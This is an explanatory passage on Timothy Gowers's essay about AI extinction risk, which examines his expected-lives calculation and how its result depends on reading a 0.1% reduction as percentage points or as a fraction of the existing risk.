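The mathematician Timothy Gowers began his essay *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026) before the subject became, in his words, "a hot topic", and then had to start again. He had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a new body founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position.

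He had put off reading about the subject because he was afraid of what he might have to do about it. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. He thinks he would have a duty to act if he believed the risk was that high, which is one reason someone might prefer not to estimate it.

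Gowers nevertheless does a calculation. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. With a world population of about 8.2 billion:

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

The calculation works only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, the gain would be 820,000 expected lives if that risk were 10%, and 82,000 if it were 1%.

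If the reduction is read as percentage points, Gowers can calculate the expected lives saved even if he is as uncertain about the risk as he says, because a fall from 50% to 49.9% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. He doesn't claim that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction, and estimating their effect may be as hard as estimating the risk itself.

The calculation also assumes that the risk starts at 0.1% or higher. If it is below 0.01%, the estimate public lists attribute to LeCun, even eliminating it would save fewer than 820,000 expected lives.
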